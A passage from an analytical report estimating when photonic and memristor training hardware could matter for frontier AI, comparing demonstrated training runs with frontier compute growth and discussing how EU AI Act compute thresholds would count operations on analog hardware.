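|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 190 | 180 | 8,372 | 97% |
| 8 × 8 | 72 | 64 | 3,176 | 90.5% |
| 16 × 16 (NTT) | 288 | 256 | 0 | 79% |

The mesh with the most photonic parameters has the lowest accuracy. In the other two networks, about 98% of the parameters are electronic. Since a linear classifier with 7,840 digital weights scores around 90%, the 8,372 electronic parameters could account for much of the 97% accuracy without the optics. The NTT score is lower, but it is better evidence of what a photonic mesh can do alone.

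Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-aware lightweight photonic spiking neural network for pattern classification*, describe a "significant scale gap" between photonic chips and the networks people want to run on them. They shrank the network to fit. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, reduced each image to fit the chip's 16 channels. The chips ran one whole layer, and software ran the rest. Accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 80.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Chip size therefore constrains even inference, which needs no backward pass.

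Memristor hardware can scale further. Aguirre and colleagues list a two-megabit digit-recognition chip with about 260 times as many cells as the 2018 training experiment used, although this chip doesn't need the repeated writing that training requires.

Size is therefore only part of the explanation. Suppose someone built a training chip with 65,536 weights, as many as Lightmatter's processor, and trained it on all 60,000 MNIST images 20 times. The run would take 65,536 × 1.2 million × 6, or about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That is more than a million times the compute of the Nokia run, but Grok 4's training would still be about 10¹⁵ times larger. To match Grok 4's training compute, the chip would have to process about 10²¹ examples. At 50 billion examples a second, roughly the speed of the fastest modulators the Nokia group mentions, this would take around 800 years.

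## What the gap says about when non-digital training could matter

Turning the gap between these experiments and frontier training runs into a date requires a growth rate and a decision about what non-digital hardware has to achieve. It might match the largest digital runs of its day, which keep getting larger. It might pass a fixed amount of compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". Or it might take over a useful part of a run that stays mostly digital. Under the same growth assumption, matching the frontier can take four times as long as passing the fixed level.

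### A fixed level and a moving one

Suppose the training compute of non-digital runs starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year. It reaches a fixed level T after

log(T / C₀) / log(g) years.

If the frontier starts at F₀ and grows by a factor f every year, only the difference in growth closes the gap. Catching up takes

log(F₀ / C₀) / log(g / f) years,

and never happens if g is no larger than f.

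The optical DFA transformer had by far the largest training run in the field, which makes it a generous starting point. The run used 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, counting each token of its text once per epoch. If runs grew tenfold a year from there, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine years and 10²⁶ in about ten. Catching up with the frontier would take much longer because it is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If it keeps growing fivefold from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would only halve each year, and catching up would take 35 years.

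| Yearly growth of non-digital runs | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to catch a frontier growing 4× a year | Growing 5× a year | Growing 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 29 | Never | Never | Never |
| 5× | 13 | 109 | Never | Never |
| 10× | 9 | 26 | 35 | 47 |
| 30× | 6 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The starting point affects these estimates less than the growth rates do. Counting every prediction the transformer made, which is the better measure of that run, gives 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and shortens the 35-year estimate to 30 years. Counting only the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations that light performed lengthens it to 40 years. Starting from the Nokia chip, growth of tenfold a year would take 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 71 years to reach the frontier.

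The 35 years is not a forecast, because frontier growth has to slow long before then. By that point both kinds of run would have reached 1.5 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. At 100 billion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of a good graphics card in 2021, a run that size would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in a million years.

Growth in the largest training runs may slow fairly soon. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The leading laboratories can keep this up by taking a larger share of the supply, but Epoch AI expects that share to be much larger within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total production. Longer runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs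 longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027.

The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has compute growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when investment growth drops to 20% a year. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, as it has since 2023, compute would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. If the frontier grows fivefold a year for four more years and 1.8-fold a year after that, non-digital runs growing tenfold a year would catch up in 16 or 17 years instead of 35. The catch-up date therefore depends heavily on when digital growth slows, which has little to do with photonics.

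The fixed level of 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to reach, but reaching it means less every year. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, making it about twice the size of the previous largest. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in less than five hours. A photonic training run that passed 10²⁵ FLOP in the mid-2030s would be a milestone for the field, but it would matter little to a developer choosing hardware for a large model.

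### No measured trend supports tenfold growth

The tenfold rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Estimating a real growth rate would require a series of comparable results, and the series in this field are short, flat or falling.

Photonic chips with a physical backward pass trained 36 phases in 2023 and 24 weights in 2025. The 2026 array built by Ren and colleagues has 256 programmable weights, but it too learned a version of XOR. Memristor networks grew from 7,992 devices in 2018 to 8,064 in 2026. The largest networks trained in free-space optics may even have become smaller. In the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, Vlieg, Offrein and Horst of IBM Research cite a 1995 experiment that trained about ten million weights stored as holograms in a light-sensitive crystal. The largest fully forward mode network, from 2024, had 1.28 million phases.

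The optical transformer doesn't belong to any of these series. Including it would show growth of nearly two trillion times in a year, from the Stanford run of 2023 to the transformer of 2024, only because the transformer's weights were digital.

### Taking over part of a digital run

Since a hybrid system can get its scale from digital hardware, buying more optical devices might seem enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B's training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 15.6 trillion tokens. LightOn's device performed about 800 projections a second in the language experiment, so at one projection per token, a run with that many tokens would need roughly 2,500 devices for 90 days. A large data centre has many more chips than that.

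Splitting the work among 2,500 devices would give the network 2,500 different feedback matrices, because no two pieces of scattering material are alike, and DFA relies on the feedback staying the same. The average of these matrices is still a fixed random matrix, but its entries are about 50 times smaller, so the useful signal would be much harder to distinguish from noise. The alternative is one device that runs 2,500 times faster, at two million projections a second. Even then, DFA scales poorly, so the developer would probably get a worse model than backpropagation would produce from the same text.

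The time saved is also limited if optics does only part of the training. If it took over work that fills 30% of a 90-day run, and did it instantly, the run would still take 63 days. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so a saving of that size would be valuable. But the optics has to beat a graphics card at the same job, and so far LightOn's device is clearly faster only for projections much wider than language models need.

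Light is much closer to being useful for moving data between digital chips than for doing the arithmetic of training. Slides by Harris (2026), *The Interconnect Foundation for High Performance AI Training and Inference*, show that Lightmatter, the company he runs, plans to place optical connections near the processor in 2027, in the same package in 2028, and in the layer beneath the chips from 2029. An abstract for another of his talks, published by the industry association SEMI, mentions simulations in which such links significantly shorten the training of large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These links could speed up frontier training within a few years, but digital chips would still do all the arithmetic.

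### Whether small demonstrations imply a long wait

The flat series are some evidence that non-digital training won't matter for a long time. Better evidence is that photonic systems still lack much of what a large training run needs besides multiplication. In the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, Bilodeau and Prucnal of Princeton University write that nearly all photonic neural systems take their settings from drivers outside the chip package and keep their data in memory on another board. Photonic designers also lack the standard design software that electronic engineers rely on. Bilodeau and Prucnal note that a display panel can control more than a million optical elements because every pixel has its own local memory. Photonic chips would need similar local memory, and no group has yet shown large photonic circuits that have it.

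Reliability is another problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Digital operators can load the last saved weights onto a spare chip and continue training, but a spare analog chip would need its own adjustment before it could take over. Nobody has had to solve this yet because every experiment so far has used one device or a handful.

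Training methods also take time to develop. Buckley, McCaughan and Oripov of the US standards institute NIST, also writing in the roadmap, credit the success of digital training methods to years of experiment and enormous investment. Those methods don't simply carry over to photonic hardware that works very differently from digital networks, and the three researchers see no guarantee that new methods will scale.

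However, the flat series partly reflect the groups' modest aims, and some designs would avoid the limits of present chips. Vlieg and colleagues want to move their holographic weights from free space onto a chip, where they expect each weight to take up about 100 square micrometres. That is 10,000 weights per square millimetre, compared with about four on the MIT chip. At that density, a billion weights would cover a tenth of a square metre, and Llama's 405 billion would cover about 40 square metres, the area of fewer than 600 standard silicon wafers.

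The design is attractive for training because the same hologram can multiply in both directions, and interfering beams can write the weight updates into it. But the prototype has shown only individual weights, and each redirects about a millionth of the light.

Learning rules may improve as well. Laydevant and McMahon of Cornell University mention in their chapter of the roadmap that others have fine-tuned digital language models of up to 30 billion parameters using perturbation alone. By the rough 2√N rule from the MIT simulations, a network that size would need about 350,000 passes to match one exact gradient step, which would make the method impractical. Fine-tuning is easier than training from scratch because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. Still, the result suggests that simple scaling rules can overestimate the number of passes needed when a network starts from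 good settings.

AI might speed up the hardware research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining development at the AI company Anthropic and reported in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

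If AI had the same effect on photonics, fitting two years' progress into one, growth would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, and catching the frontier would take eight years instead of 35. But chips also have to be fabricated and packaged. Suppose that takes half of the time in each round of research and AI doesn't shorten it, but AI doubles the speed of the rest. Progress would then be a third faster, growth would rise to about 22-fold a year, and catching up would take 17 years.

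METR studied the development of models, mostly through tasks that are easy to check, so its findings are weak evidence about hardware. They apply better to learning rules such as DFA, which researchers can test entirely in software. Where a trend is flat, doubling the rate of progress would make no difference. AI will also help designers improve digital chips, so non-digital hardware would have to catch up with a rising standard.

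Small size alone is therefore weak evidence for a long wait. The missing memory, control electronics and software are stronger evidence, because more ambitious experiments would run into them sooner. Together they make it very unlikely that non-digital hardware will match the frontier within ten years, but they don't justify an estimate as precise as 35 years.

### What laboratories and companies plan

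The most relevant public roadmap for optical training gives goals without dates. Laydevant and McMahon call scaling to ImageNet or GPT-level language tasks "a major open challenge". They think large-scale optical training may use neither today's methods nor today's hardware. Vlieg and colleagues, funded through the EU projects ChipAI, POST-DIGITAL and PHOENIX, aim for a chip that trains networks with millions of parameters and transmits about a tenth of the light. Their next steps are a better material, probably lithium niobate or barium titanate, and a programmable input with many channels.

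Companies give more specific dates, but mostly for uses of light other than training. Lightmatter's dated plans in Harris's slides are for connections between chips. Q.ANT, a German company, has photonic processors running at supercomputing centres in Munich and Jülich, and Jon Peddie Research reports that two more centres were due to receive them in early 2026. The processors work alongside ordinary ones on jobs such as image processing and physics simulations. Q.ANT's Förtsch acknowledges that running large language models on them isn't yet worthwhile, and training such models would be harder.

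Earlier predictions in the field have a mixed record. In 2016 Gokmen and Vlasov estimated that a resistive chip could speed up training 30,000-fold. Ten years later, the largest hardware test of IBM's AGAD algorithm, which builds on that work, trained four weights. In 2018 Li, Belkin and colleagues expected a memristor array with half a million devices in the near future. Larger chips did arrive, but they only run networks trained elsewhere.

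The field has been fairly good at predicting what it could demonstrate next, but much too optimistic about how quickly demonstrations would grow. Optical backpropagation took five years to go from proposal to working chip, and the Nokia group took about two more to achieve the next step that Pai named in 2023.

### Counting operations that never happen

A compute threshold can be applied only if someone can count a run's operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let providers choose between two methods, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed in FLOP per second and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The other is to count operations from the network's design, which for many large language models comes to the usual 6 × N × D. The guidelines cover "GPUs or other hardware units", but their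 counting instructions don't mention analog devices.

The two methods usually give similar estimates on digital hardware. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two. On optical hardware, the difference can be much larger. LightOn rates its device at 1,500 trillion operations per second, so 20 hours at the full rating would be 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 300 times the 6 × N × D estimate for the entire language run, which includes the graphics card's share.

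Precision is another difficulty. The guidelines count every operation equally, whether it uses 32 bits or four. Neurophos, an American company developing an optical chip that multiplies by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, compares its performance with Nvidia's in four-bit operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors*. Regulators could use that number, but an analog device's precision depends on noise and light level, so "four-bit" describes its performance only under certain conditions.

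The training method can raise or lower the operation count. If optics did the whole backward pass and all the updates in a run equivalent to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only the forward pass would remain on digital chips. A provider who counted just those chips would report 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold. Perturbation raises the count because its extra forward passes multiply the operations for a billion-parameter network by about 21,000. Counting them all could put such a network over the threshold, even though backpropagation would have trained it equally well with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

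Physics-aware training also raises a legal question. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models, and a provider might argue that the digital model of the device is an auxiliary model. The compute used to calculate gradients with that model should still count, because it contributes directly to the parameter updates.

The most sensible rule would be to count the arithmetic that an equivalent digital run would need, as 6 × N × D does. This would overstate the abilities of a network trained by a weaker method such as DFA, but for a safety threshold, overestimating is better than underestimating. Regulators would still have to agree on how to count operations in free-space optics.

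The compute figure would be harder to check than to define. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly because outsiders can roughly check its results against what compute providers know about their machines. That check is not possible for analog hardware without a meaningful FLOP rating. Regulators would then have to rely on the network's design and dataset size, which developers often treat as confidential.

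None of this is urgent, because the EU threshold is 27 million times the compute of the largest run in the field. Among eight ordinary digital models listed by the European Commission, with roughly 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the lowest training compute is 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is 200,000 times that of the optically trained transformer.

The threshold may also move. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under current trends, that would mean raising it four- to fivefold a year, in line with growth in compute. If it rose fivefold a year, non-digital runs growing tenfold a year would take 29 years to reach it instead of nine.

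### Signs that would shorten the estimate

The developments in the table would be good reasons to expect non-digital training sooner. The levels are judgements about what would clearly break with results so far, not published targets.

| What to watch | Level that would matter | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on a photonic chip with a physical backward pass | 10,000 | Tens, on arrays of up to 256 |
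| Growth in training compute on one type of hardware | Tenfold a year for three years | No such series |
| Density of trained photonic weights | 10,000 per square millimetre | About 4 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, with all weights trained on physical hardware from scratch | Within 1 percentage point of the digital version | No such result; 3.5 points behind on the easier Fashion-MNIST |
| Rate at which DFA's loss falls with compute | Exponent of −0.07 above a billion parameters | −0.04, up to 509 million parameters |
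| Time for optical training to reach the same loss as a graphics card | Less than the graphics card takes | At least 6 times as long for the same number of epochs |
| Pulses that analog memory survives | 10¹² | Tests to about 10⁸ |
| Share of a run above 10²⁵ FLOP performed by non-digital hardware | 1% | 0.1% of a run 27 million times smaller than that |

Training a photonic chip with 10,000 weights on MNIST for 20 epochs would take 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about 250,000 times the Nokia run. That increase is equivalent to more than five years of tenfold annual growth. Existing manufacturing can probably produce a chip with 10,000 weights, since Lightmatter's inference processor has 65,536.

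Three years of tenfold growth would be more informative, because it would replace the assumed rate in these calculations with a measured one. The DFA exponent is the easiest sign to check, because a better learning rule can be tested on graphics cards without new hardware. Without that improvement, a faster optical device would mostly train weaker models in less time.
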